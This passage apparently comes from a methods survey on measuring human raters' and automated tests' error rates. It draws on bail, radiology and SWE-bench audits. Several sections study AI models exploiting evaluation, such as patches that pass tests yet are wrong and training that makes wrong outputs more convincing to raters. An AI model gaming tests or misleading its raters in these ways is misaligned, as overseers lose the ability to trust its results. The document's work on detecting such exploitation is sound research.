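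Other recent tests also found modest savings in human labels. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a judge was wrong by about 13 points on average, and combining it with human labels gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than the labels alone, an improvement that would otherwise take roughly 40% to 55% more labels. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which covers ratings of AI on occupational tasks, tuned weights changed the standard error by only −4% to +2%, while giving a weak judge full weight raised it by up to 80%. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with another model on text questions, and the judge could reduce the number of human labels in only six, even under ideal conditions. No pairing could do so on questions with images. They used a Rogan–Gladen correction, though, so PPI++ might have done better.

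PPI++ also needs enough labels to choose its weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels and cites evidence that, with very few labels, these methods can do worse than using the labels alone.

A judge may make different mistakes with different models, so it is risky to save more labels by measuring its error rates once and reusing them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but with shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead, at 14 to 15 points. In a partly simulated comparison of four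 AI agents, Ameur and colleagues found errors of up to 24.5 points with reused error rates and less than 0.3 points with random human checks of each agent.

In a study of exploitation, reusing error rates from before training would assume that the effect being studied is absent. Training that makes wrong outputs more convincing to people may also make them more convincing to a judge, so the judge's earlier error rates can't be trusted. Each version of the model needs its own expert labels for both approved and rejected outputs.

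### When the two halves get different checks

Researchers may want to save money by re-grading approvals carefully and using a cheaper check for rejections, which is called differential verification. Pavlou and colleagues illustrate it with PIOPED, a 1990 study of lung scans for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the reference test, an angiogram. Investigators followed the other 74 for a year and counted them as healthy because no sign of an embolism appeared.

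These scans were right for 91% of the 57 patients who had angiograms and 96% of all 131 patients. Those percentages imply that the angiograms found embolisms in five patients. At the same rate, six or seven of the other 74 patients would have had one. Those patients may have been healthier, since doctors had not sent them for an angiogram, or a year of follow-up may have missed clots that caused no symptoms. The investigators thought the true figure was between 91% and 96%, probably nearer 96%.

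Studies of a blood test used after abdominal surgery have a similar problem. In the studies reviewed in *Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein to rule out infectious complications*, patients with high readings usually had a scan, while doctors just watched the others for symptoms. Only one study scanned everyone.

Pavlou and colleagues explain that a weaker check on the negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In the raters' example, suppose hurried experts look at all 340 rejections and recognise only 30 of the 60 good ones. The false-negative rate then appears to be 30/570, or 5.3%, instead of 10%, and the false-positive rate 120/430, or 27.9%, instead of 30%. A check that is too generous makes sensitivity and specificity look too low. Without correction, the judge model that labelled 80 rejections good would give rates of 12.9% and 31.6%. If researchers changed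 the check on rejections between the two versions of a model, they could easily mistake the effect of that change for an effect of training.

Pavlou and colleagues also cite a review of 184 diagnostic studies by Lijmer and colleagues. It compared studies by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the product of the two correct counts divided by the product of the two wrong ones. The ratio was 2.2 times as high in studies with differential verification as in those without it, but no higher in studies with partial verification. Partial verification can still bias the false-positive rate without changing the odds ratio. With all the rejections re-graded, the raters' odds ratio is (540 × 280)/(120 × 60) = 21. With a random tenth of them re-graded, it is (540 × 28)/(120 × 6), which is also 21, but the complete-case false-positive rate rises from 30% to 81%.

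Even the same experts may apply different standards to approved and rejected outputs if they know the raters' verdicts. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias and note that a positive first test can make a reader search harder for disease. Experts should therefore grade approvals and rejections in one shuffled set, without seeing the verdicts and with the same time allowed for each output.

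Having several experts grade some outputs independently would also show how reliable the reference is. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right. They reanalysed readings by three experienced radiologists, who had each checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Three readers are enough to estimate each one's error rates without a reference test, provided their mistakes are independent. On that assumption, each radiologist had missed between 24% and 36% of the cases.

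## Bail decisions: inferring unchecked cases from lenient decision-makers

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial, sometimes on payment of bail. Only released defendants can miss a court date or get arrested again, so nobody learns what the others would have done. Release corresponds to approval, and a defendant who would miss court or be rearrested corresponds to a wrong output. A court can't fill in the missing outcomes by releasing a random sample of the defendants its judges consider risky, the way experts can re-grade a random sample of rejected outputs.

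The selective labels problem arises whenever a person's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues described it at about the same time. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats it as a current obstacle to testing AI systems that advise or replace human decision-makers, because the test data come from the same decisions that the system is meant to improve.

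Detained defendants are probably a greater risk than released defendants of the same age with the same charge and criminal record, because judges also act on things that no database records, such as demeanour. The outcomes are therefore not missing at random, and predicting how detained defendants would have behaved from similar released ones would probably underestimate their risk. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. For example, if judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, there are no released defendants to compare them with, which violates the positivity assumption.

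Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in leniency between judges. Their method, called contraction, starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released. It removes those whom a predictive model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares misconduct among those who remain with misconduct among the people the stricter judge released. This can show whether following the model would lead to better decisions than the stricter judge's, but not how many of the people detained by even the most lenient judges would have misbehaved, so the judges' error rates remain unknown.

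### Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates the missing number from the same kind of differences, using 595,186 New York cases decided by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. The judges released 73.0% of defendants, and 29.9% of those released missed court or were rearrested. From these figures alone, the share of all defendants who would do either if released could be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

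The method relies on how New York assigns cases. Judges rotate through court shifts, and police and lawyers can rarely predict who will hear a case. Judges who work in the same court at the same time therefore see similar defendants, about the same share of whom would misbehave if released. Yet some judges release many more people than others.

For each judge, Arnold and colleagues calculate the release rate and the misconduct rate among released defendants, adjusting both for court and time. Misconduct tends to be higher among the people whom lenient judges release, because these judges also release riskier defendants. Arnold and colleagues fit a line or curve to this trend and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would see the misconduct of all defendants, so the trend's value at that point estimates the base rate.

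The base rate then gives every judge's error rates. If a judge releases a share *R* of defendants, a share *m* of those released misbehave, and the base rate is *w*, then

false-positive rate = *R* × *m* / *w*

false-negative rate = 1 − *R* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *w*).

The false-positive rate here is the share of defendants the judge releases among those who would misbehave, and the false-negative rate is the share the judge detains among those who would not.

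To measure discrimination, Arnold and colleagues estimated separate base rates for white and Black defendants. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic curve and a "local" line, which gives most weight to the judges with the highest release rates. The error rates below combine their base rates with their counts of released defendants.

| Trend | Defendants | Base rate | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
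|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | White | 33.8% | 61% | 15% |
| Straight line | Black | 40.0% | 57% | 22% |
| Quadratic | White | 31.9% | 64% | 18% |
| Quadratic | Black | 39.4% | 58% | 23% |
| Local line | White | 34.6% | 59% | 14% |
| Local line | Black | 43.6% | 52% | 17% |

Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same courts and periods. The gap between white and Black defendants who would have behaved alike if released was 4.2 points with the local line and 5.4 points with the other two trends. Discrimination therefore explained roughly two-thirds of the overall gap on the lowest estimate.

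It is much less clear which defendants the discrimination affects. With the straight line, the estimated gap is 3.3 points among defendants who would misbehave and 6.6 points among those who wouldn't. With the local line, the estimates are nearly reversed, at 6.6 and 2.7 points. A study of raters could have the same problem, because a modest change in the base rate can make one error rate look better and the other worse.

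### Testing the assumptions

Arnold and colleagues checked the random assignment by testing whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted the leniency of their judge. The relationships were tiny, and a joint test gave a p-value of 0.11, so there was no clear sign that lenient judges saw different kinds of defendants.

They then used data on the released defendants to build a formula that predicts misconduct from recorded characteristics, and calculated predicted risk for every defendant, including those detained. To test the trends, they extended the trend in predicted risk among released defendants to a release rate of 100% and compared the result with the known average for all defendants. The local line's 95% interval contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is encouraging, but the test can't detect problems caused by the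 judges' unrecorded impressions.

Data from the most lenient judges also limit the range of possible base rates without any extrapolation. When judges release 90% of defendants, 27.7% of all white defendants and 34.9% of all Black defendants are released and then misbehave. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 10% would misbehave if released, so the base rate is between 27.7% and 37.7% for white defendants and between 34.9% and 44.9% for Black defendants. At a release rate of 80%, each range would be twice as wide.

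Within these limits, the choice of trend makes a large difference. For Black defendants, the local line's base rate of 43.6% implies that about 87% of the people these lenient judges detained would have misbehaved, while the straight line's 40.0% implies about 51%. Both are possible, and the data contain no outcomes that could settle which is closer to the truth.

### When decision-makers differ in skill

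Judges may differ in how well they recognise risk as well as in how much of it they accept. Arnold and colleagues show that, in a simple model, fitting a straight line still gives the correct base rate if this skill is unrelated to leniency. If skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the fit requires a quadratic curve.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a strong relationship of this kind among radiologists. They studied 4.66 million chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists for US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia get antibiotics, after which doctors often can't tell whether the diagnosis was right. But if a radiologist misses a case, the patient usually comes back, so the researchers counted pneumonia diagnoses over the next ten days. They therefore had outcomes only for patients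 the radiologists had cleared, and a missed case corresponds to a wrong approval.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. Chan and colleagues estimate that the average radiologist considered a missed case 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, so the less skilled ones diagnosed more patients to be safe but still missed more. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates.

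Extending a straight line to a radiologist who diagnosed nobody would give an impossible result here. It would put the share of patients with pneumonia below the average share of patients with a missed case, even though every missed case is a patient with pneumonia. Without a model of how radiologists decide, the data only narrow the share of patients with pneumonia to between 1.5% and 7.3%. Chan and colleagues' model gives 5.1%, but it requires assuming a particular statistical distribution for what radiologists see in the X-rays.

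Some comparisons don't require the base rate. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague and also misses more cases must be less skilled, provided the two see similar patients. Likewise, a rater who rejects more outputs than another but also approves more wrong ones is the worse judge of quality.

Bail judges differ in skill too. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which the extra defendants released by lenient judges added about as much crime as randomly chosen defendants would have. When Arnold and colleagues fitted a model that allows for differences in skill, the base rates rose to 39.1% for white defendants and 44.1% for Black defendants. The rate for white defendants is above the upper limit of 37.7% from the lenient judges, so the model may not describe those judges well.

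### Three raters

Suppose three raters each grade a separate random batch of one model's outputs, and experts re-grade everything the raters approve.

| Rater | Approved | Approved and wrong | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 8% | 16.0% |
| Middle | 70% | 18% | 25.7% |
| Lenient | 90% | 32% | 35.6% |

A straight line through the last column reaches 40.4% at an approval rate of 100%. Researchers could also extend the approved-and-wrong rate to that point, which gives 39% with a line through the middle and lenient raters and 40.5% with a curve through all three. By these estimates, the base rate of wrong outputs is about 39% to 41%. Dividing the middle rater's approved-and-wrong rate of 18% by this base rate gives a false-positive rate of 44% to 46%.

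The next table includes the limits that hold without extrapolation. Wrong outputs that the lenient rater approved make up 32% of all outputs, so at least 32% are wrong. That rater rejected only another 10%, so at most 42% are wrong, even if every rejected output is wrong.

| Base rate of wrong outputs | False-positive rate: strict, middle, lenient | False-negative rate: strict, middle, lenient |
|---|---|---|
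| 32% (lower limit) | 25%, 56%, 100% | 38%, 24%, 15% |
| 39% | 21%, 46%, 82% | 31%, 15%, 5% |
| 41% | 20%, 44%, 78% | 29%, 12%, 2% |
| 42% (upper limit) | 19%, 43%, 76% | 28%, 10%, 0% |

The lenient rater is useful even to researchers who distrust the trend. The middle rater's batch alone is consistent with a false-positive rate from 37.5% to 100%. Adding the lenient rater's batch narrows the range to between 43% and 56%, assuming only that the batches are alike. If no rater approves more than 70% of outputs, researchers have to extrapolate much further, relying on the shape of the trend.

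Differences in skill between raters can make the straight-line estimate wrong. Suppose that 40% of outputs are wrong and the lenient rater approves 90% of outputs at random. Then 36% of that rater's outputs are approved and wrong, not 32%, and the straight line gives a base rate of 45%. The middle rater's false-positive rate would appear to be 40% when it is really 45%. The limits from the lenient rater's results, 36% to 46%, would still contain the true base rate. The lenient rater could also reach 36% by getting harder outputs than the others, so researchers should assign outputs at random instead of letting raters choose.

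Sampling error is also a problem. With 1,000 outputs per rater, the base rate estimated from the straight line has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the estimate from the curve has a margin of about 6. If researchers used the straight line before and after training, the change in the middle rater's false-positive rate would have a margin of about 9 points, even with 2,100 re-graded approvals for each version of the model. In the earlier example, experts re-graded only 660 approvals and 34 random rejections, and the margin was about 8 points. Extrapolation is therefore mainly useful for old data for which nobody kept the rejected outputs.

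### Taking the base rate from prior information

If a study has no lenient raters, researchers can take the base rate from outside the study. Hajivandi, Ghafarian Shirazi and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Bayesian Analysis With Informative Prior on Disease Prevalence*, which evaluates an ultrasound test for polyps in the womb. The test was positive in 47 of 238 women whose fertility treatment had repeatedly failed. Doctors examined those 47 with a camera and confirmed polyps in 37, but the analysis treats the 191 women with negative tests as unchecked.

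A gynaecologist and a midwife each gave a best guess and a range for the share of such women who have polyps. Hajivandi and colleagues turned these into a prior distribution and estimated a sensitivity of 74% (95% interval 51% to 93%) and a specificity of about 93%.

The data had little influence on that sensitivity. The experts' prior averages 14%, but the 37 confirmed polyps alone amount to 15.5% of the women. Hajivandi and colleagues therefore cut off the prior just above 15%, since lower values would imply a sensitivity above 100%. The cut removes about 62% of the prior, which suggests the experts' guesses were too low for these women. The remaining prior alone would give an average sensitivity of about 70%, close to the published figure.

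Sensitivity is simply 37 divided by the number of women with polyps, so a wrong prior changes it directly:

| Assumed share of women with polyps | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 78% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 62% | 94.4% |
| 30% | 52% | 94.0% |
| 40% | 39% | 93.0% |

Specificity barely moves, because most of the women have no polyps under any of these assumptions.

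In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 120 were approved and wrong, so the false-positive rate is 12% divided by the base rate of wrong outputs. The true base rate of 40% gives a false-positive rate of 30%. An assumed base rate of 30% would raise the estimated false-positive rate to 40% and the estimated false-negative rate from 10% to 23%.

Using the same prior before and after training is even riskier. Suppose training reduces the base rate of wrong outputs from 40% to 36%, while the false-positive rate rises from 30% to 33.3% and the false-negative rate stays at 10%. Out of every 1,000 outputs, raters still approve 120 wrong ones, but they now approve 576 good ones instead of 540. Researchers who kept the 40% prior would calculate an unchanged false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of only 4%. They would conclude that raters had become better at recognising good work and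 miss that the model's wrong answers had become harder for raters to catch.

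## Re-checks of ChatGPT answers rated flawless and of code that passed its tests

AI developers can re-grade any output they have kept, but several prominent audits cover only approved outputs or only rejected ones, and some cover only a subset of those.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques pointing out errors in answers, mainly in code. They then ran it on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor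 gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless.

### What the 24% can bound

Reviewers checked only answers that an annotator had rated flawless and CriticGPT had then objected to. Those answers are probably worse than the other flawless-rated ones, so 24% is probably higher than the share of all flawless ratings that were wrong. To measure that share, reviewers would have had to check every flawless-rated answer or a random sample of them.

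Let *f* be the share of answers rated flawless in which CriticGPT claimed a problem. If the reviewers were right, at least 0.24*f* of all answers rated flawless had flaws. The other 1 − *f* went unreviewed, so the flawed share could be as high as 0.24*f* + (1 − *f*).

| Flawless answers with a claimed problem (*f*) | Lowest possible share flawed | Highest possible share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 92.4% |
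| 25% | 6% | 81% |
| 50% | 12% | 62% |
| 100% | 24% | 24% |

McAleese and colleagues don't report *f* alongside the 24%, so readers can't tell which row applies.

The 24% isn't a false-positive rate either, because it leaves out the flawed answers that annotators marked down.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 660, of which 120 were wrong. Suppose a critic flags 200 of the 660 and experts find that 48 of those are wrong. That error rate is also 24%, but 18.2% of all approvals are wrong and the true false-positive rate is 30%. The experts never see the other 72 wrong approvals, so their results are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from 12% to 100%. Re-grading all the approvals would have raised the lower limit to 26%.

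Relying on flags is particularly risky when comparing a model before and after training, because training can change which errors the critic flags. Suppose wrong approvals rise from 120 to 150, but the errors become subtler and the critic flags only 30 of them instead of 48. Experts who re-check only flagged outputs would find fewer wrong approvals even though there are more. CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model, so it may well miss some of the same errors as the models it checks.

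McAleese and colleagues also scored the critiques with a reward model, and reviewers were more likely to find a problem in answers whose critiques scored high. Reviewing those answers first is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it makes the percentage even harder to interpret, because the result depends on how far down the ranked list reviewers go.

### Why 24% and 6% measure different things

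The two groups of reviewers seem to have checked different answers, so the gap between 24% and 6% doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% appears to cover answers rated flawless in general.

Suppose CriticGPT objected to a quarter of the answers rated flawless, including every one that was actually flawed. Then 24% of that quarter, or 6% of all answers rated flawless, would be flawed. A contractor who checked them all without help and noticed every flaw would also report 6%. The whole gap between 24% and 6% would come from the choice of answers, and none of it from reading the critiques. If CriticGPT instead objected to nearly every answer, almost the whole gap would come from reading the critiques.

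Critiques can also mislead reviewers. CriticGPT sometimes invents problems, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing them. The 6% figure measures how often a second contractor disagreed with the first, but two people with similar training and time are likely to miss many of the same errors.

Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers, one with critiques and one without. They would also need both groups to review a random sample of unflagged answers.

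### Bugs that raters had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on two sets of faulty code. The first, Human Detected Bugs, consists of programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. These are wrong outputs that the rater correctly rejected.

The set therefore excludes both bugs that raters missed and good answers that they marked down by mistake. If we used it to measure the original raters, they would appear to catch 100% of bugs, however careless they had been with other answers. It also can't stand in for the answers that the flawless re-check left out, because researchers included only low-scoring answers with a clear problem. McAleese and colleagues note that people usually find these bugs easier to spot, and that a person had already caught each of them once.

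The second set, Human Inserted Bugs, avoids this selection. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and recorded each one, so researchers know about every inserted bug whether or not a rater noticed it, and can measure how often reviewers miss one. Contractors reviewing the code without help caught far fewer of these bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. However, the contractors who inserted the bugs had instructions to choose ones that a critic would miss at least one time in three. The inserted bugs are harder to spot and more severe than ChatGPT's natural errors, so reviewers' miss rates on them may not apply to ordinary answers.

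OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that OpenAI's coding agent had written by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments. If each pull request with comments had only one, authors would have changed code in about 17% of all the agent's pull requests. This figure leaves out any bugs in the 64% without comments. Trębacz and colleagues also measured how many known bugs the reviewer catches, but they point out that their test set includes only issues that people had already identified.

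### Audits of code that passed

In coding benchmarks, automated tests serve as the rater. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from real problems that users reported in open-source software. The model is given the report and the code, and writes a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the problem. The benchmark then runs tests that the model wasn't given. Some check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. A patch that passes them all counts as correct. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, to compare models.

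Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited all 877 passing patches from three coding tools on these 500 tasks. The benchmark had run only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran every test in each project, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then used a language model to write new tests that would behave differently on the tool's patch and the developers' own patch. These tests flagged 260 patches (29.6%), including 45 of the 68. A difference doesn't prove a patch is wrong, so they examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the problem report didn't specify the behaviour in question.

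Like the flawless re-check, this manual review covers only approvals that a critic had flagged. The difference is that Wang and colleagues report the flag rate. We can therefore work out how many passing patches were wrong under various assumptions:

| What counts as wrong | Wrong patches | Share of the 877 |
|---|---|---|
| Only patches that failed a developer test or that reviewers judged wrong | 79 | 9% |
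| The same, with the sample scaled up to all 260 flagged patches | about 97 | 11% |
| The same, with undecided patches also counted as wrong | about 270 | 31% |

Wang and colleagues' own estimate is 11%. Neither check flagged 594 of the patches, and all three rows count these as correct although nobody inspected them, so 11% is best read as a cautious estimate.

Other audits have found higher shares. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the benchmark by adding tests for code that the original tests never ran, along with tests that catch deliberately faulty patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%. Stronger tests can also reject good patches. *SWE-ABS* reports that an inspection found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own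 patch, and that these tests were revised or removed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, studied a different collection of tasks, SWE-Gym, which developers use for training. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a runnable example showed that it had broken something. By that rule, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined. Zhang and colleagues call the wrong patches "false positives", but 26.1% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, not a false positive rate.

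A patch can also work without being good enough for real software. In 2026, researchers asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge each of 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which these were, and accepted only 68% of them.

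The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had bugs, but in others the maintainers objected to the code's quality.

Dividing by 68% is the same as applying the Rogan–Gladen correction and assuming that maintainers never accept a bad change. It also assumes that they wrongly reject AI-written changes as often as human-written ones. The 68% comes from only 47 human-written changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The baseline is still valuable because it shows how harsh the reference grade is, and without it readers might attribute every rejection to the AI.

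### Audits of code that failed

Tests can also reject correct patches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem report, so correct patches that used another name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had various problems.

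At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were therefore flawed. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests. Wu and colleagues make the same point and say that a benchmark-wide estimate would need a representative sample.

Zhang and colleagues measured how strong this kind of selection can be. They had two language models look for tests in SWE-Gym that might reject a correct fix, then confirmed each suspicion by writing an alternative fix and running the tests on it. In one set of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes but not always. Auditing only the unsolved tasks would therefore give a very inaccurate estimate for the rest.

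In an earlier OpenAI check, reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the original SWE-bench. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. That figure is probably too high for the original benchmark, since one reviewer's objection was enough to flag a task. Its closeness to the 59.4% from 2026 is a coincidence, because the 2026 figure covers only tasks that had passed this strict filter and that o3 then struggled with. Three reviewers had passed each of the 82 tasks later found to be flawed, so even a careful re-grade can miss many flaws.

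After abandoning the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as possibly broken. Researchers using AI agents confirmed 200 of these, and a separate group of engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If a tenth of those were broken, the broken share by the engineers' count would rise from 34% to 40%.

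A small random check of unflagged cases can show whether partial verification bias matters. Zhang and colleagues checked 79 tasks that their audit had cleared and found unfair tests in two. The 95% interval for the share of cleared tasks with unfair tests is 0.3% to 8.8%, so the audit probably didn't miss many.

### Can the two kinds of audit be combined?

Audits of passing patches fill one row of the outcome table, and an audit of failing patches might fill the other. The three tools that Wang and colleagues studied made 1,500 attempts, of which 877 passed and 623 failed. If about 97 of the passing patches were wrong, about 780 were good. To calculate the tests' error rates, we then need only the number of failing patches that were good.

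One possible source is OpenAI's 59.4% figure. Another is the study in which maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests. The changes covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of them (3.7%).

| Assumed share of the 623 failing patches that were good | Tests' false-positive rate | Tests' false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| 3.7% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
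| 59.4% | 27.7% | 32.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 44.4% |

The two sources give false-negative rates of 3% and 32%, and neither is a sound estimate for these patches.

OpenAI's figure counts flawed tasks, not wrongly rejected patches. A task is flawed if its tests would reject some correct patches, but a model may still submit a wrong patch for it, which the tests correctly reject. A model can also pass a flawed task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning included it from memory of the software's release notes.

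The maintainers' figure is closer to what we need, because they judged actual patches. But the 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check, and the researchers hadn't chosen them at random. One task in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. The tasks, models and reviewers also differed from those in Wang and colleagues' study.

The standards also differ. Wang and colleagues asked whether a patch met the stated requirements without introducing errors, while the maintainers asked whether they would accept it into their project. Counting Wang and colleagues' undecided patches as wrong would raise the false-positive rate in the second row from 14% to 31%, a larger change than switching from the maintainers' figure to OpenAI's.

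Zhang and colleagues come closest to auditing both approvals and rejections, since they used the same two families of language models to look for errors in each. But they counted wrong approvals by patch and unfair rejections by task. They also measured wrong approvals only on the tasks that remained after they removed or repaired those with unfair tests. Their figures therefore can't be used to fill in all four outcomes for one set of patches.

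To get usable error rates, graders who don't know the test results would have to re-grade random samples of both the passing and the failing patches from one model's attempts at one set of tasks. The maintainers knew that the patches in the main study had passed the tests, which may have made them more lenient.

### Learning from the tests' verdicts

Audits of passing code can still help show whether a model is exploiting its tests if researchers compare the approved-and-wrong rate under two conditions. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 tasks, then revised them using the results of automatically generated tests. The researchers kept the benchmark's own tests for a final check.

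| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of those, failed the final check | Approved-and-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 | 15.8% |

After revision, each model had 22 more patches approved, and wrong patches made up more than half of the increase. Unless revision also increased the total number of wrong patches, the generated tests' false-positive rate must have risen. Counting the wrong patches that failed the generated tests would show whether it did.

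The models in that experiment only revised their patches, but Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in training. They trained one copy of a small model on 512 audited tasks and another on the same tasks with extra tests, which caught about a quarter of the known wrong approvals. On the tasks with extra tests, the second copy's success rate during training was 13 points lower than the first's. However, when they applied the extra tests to the first copy's patches, its success rate fell by about as much. The first copy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps that the extra tests closed. Both copies could still have learned to exploit the remaining gaps, because the extra tests missed about three-quarters of the known wrong approvals.

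## An RLHF experiment in which the truth was known for every output

In the patch-revision experiment, either the generated tests had become easier to fool or the models had written more wrong patches. Any comparison of a model before and after training has the same ambiguity, because

approved-and-wrong rate = *w* × FPR,

where *w* is the base rate of wrong outputs and FPR the false-positive rate, and training can change both. Experts who re-grade only approved outputs measure the left-hand side. To separate the two factors, they also need to know how many rejected outputs are wrong.

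### Two ways to misread the approvals

In the 1,000-output example, suppose training goes wrong in one of two ways. It might make the model less accurate while raters stay as careful as before. Or it might make the model more accurate but make its remaining errors twice as likely to get past raters.

| | Before training | Less accurate, same raters | More accurate, errors more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
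| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Approved good outputs | 540 | 360 | 720 |
| Approved wrong outputs | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong share of approvals | 18.2% | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| Approved-and-wrong rate | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Approval rate | 66% | 54% | 84% |

If experts re-grade only the outputs that raters approved, the less accurate model produces a false alarm, because both measures of wrong approvals rise even though raters are no easier to fool. The more accurate model looks harmless or even improved, so the study misses the exploitation.

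The approvals alone are consistent with a false-positive rate of 26% to 100% before training and 43% to 100% for the more accurate model, so they can't show whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

Researchers sometimes compare approval with accuracy instead. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap between them as

approval rate − accuracy = *w* × FPR − (1 − *w*) × FNR,

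where FNR is the false-negative rate. The gap is 6 points before training. It grows to 14 points for the less accurate model, whose raters haven't changed, and shrinks to 4 for the model that fools them twice as often. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless accuracy stays about the same, and even then it could mean that raters are rejecting fewer good outputs.

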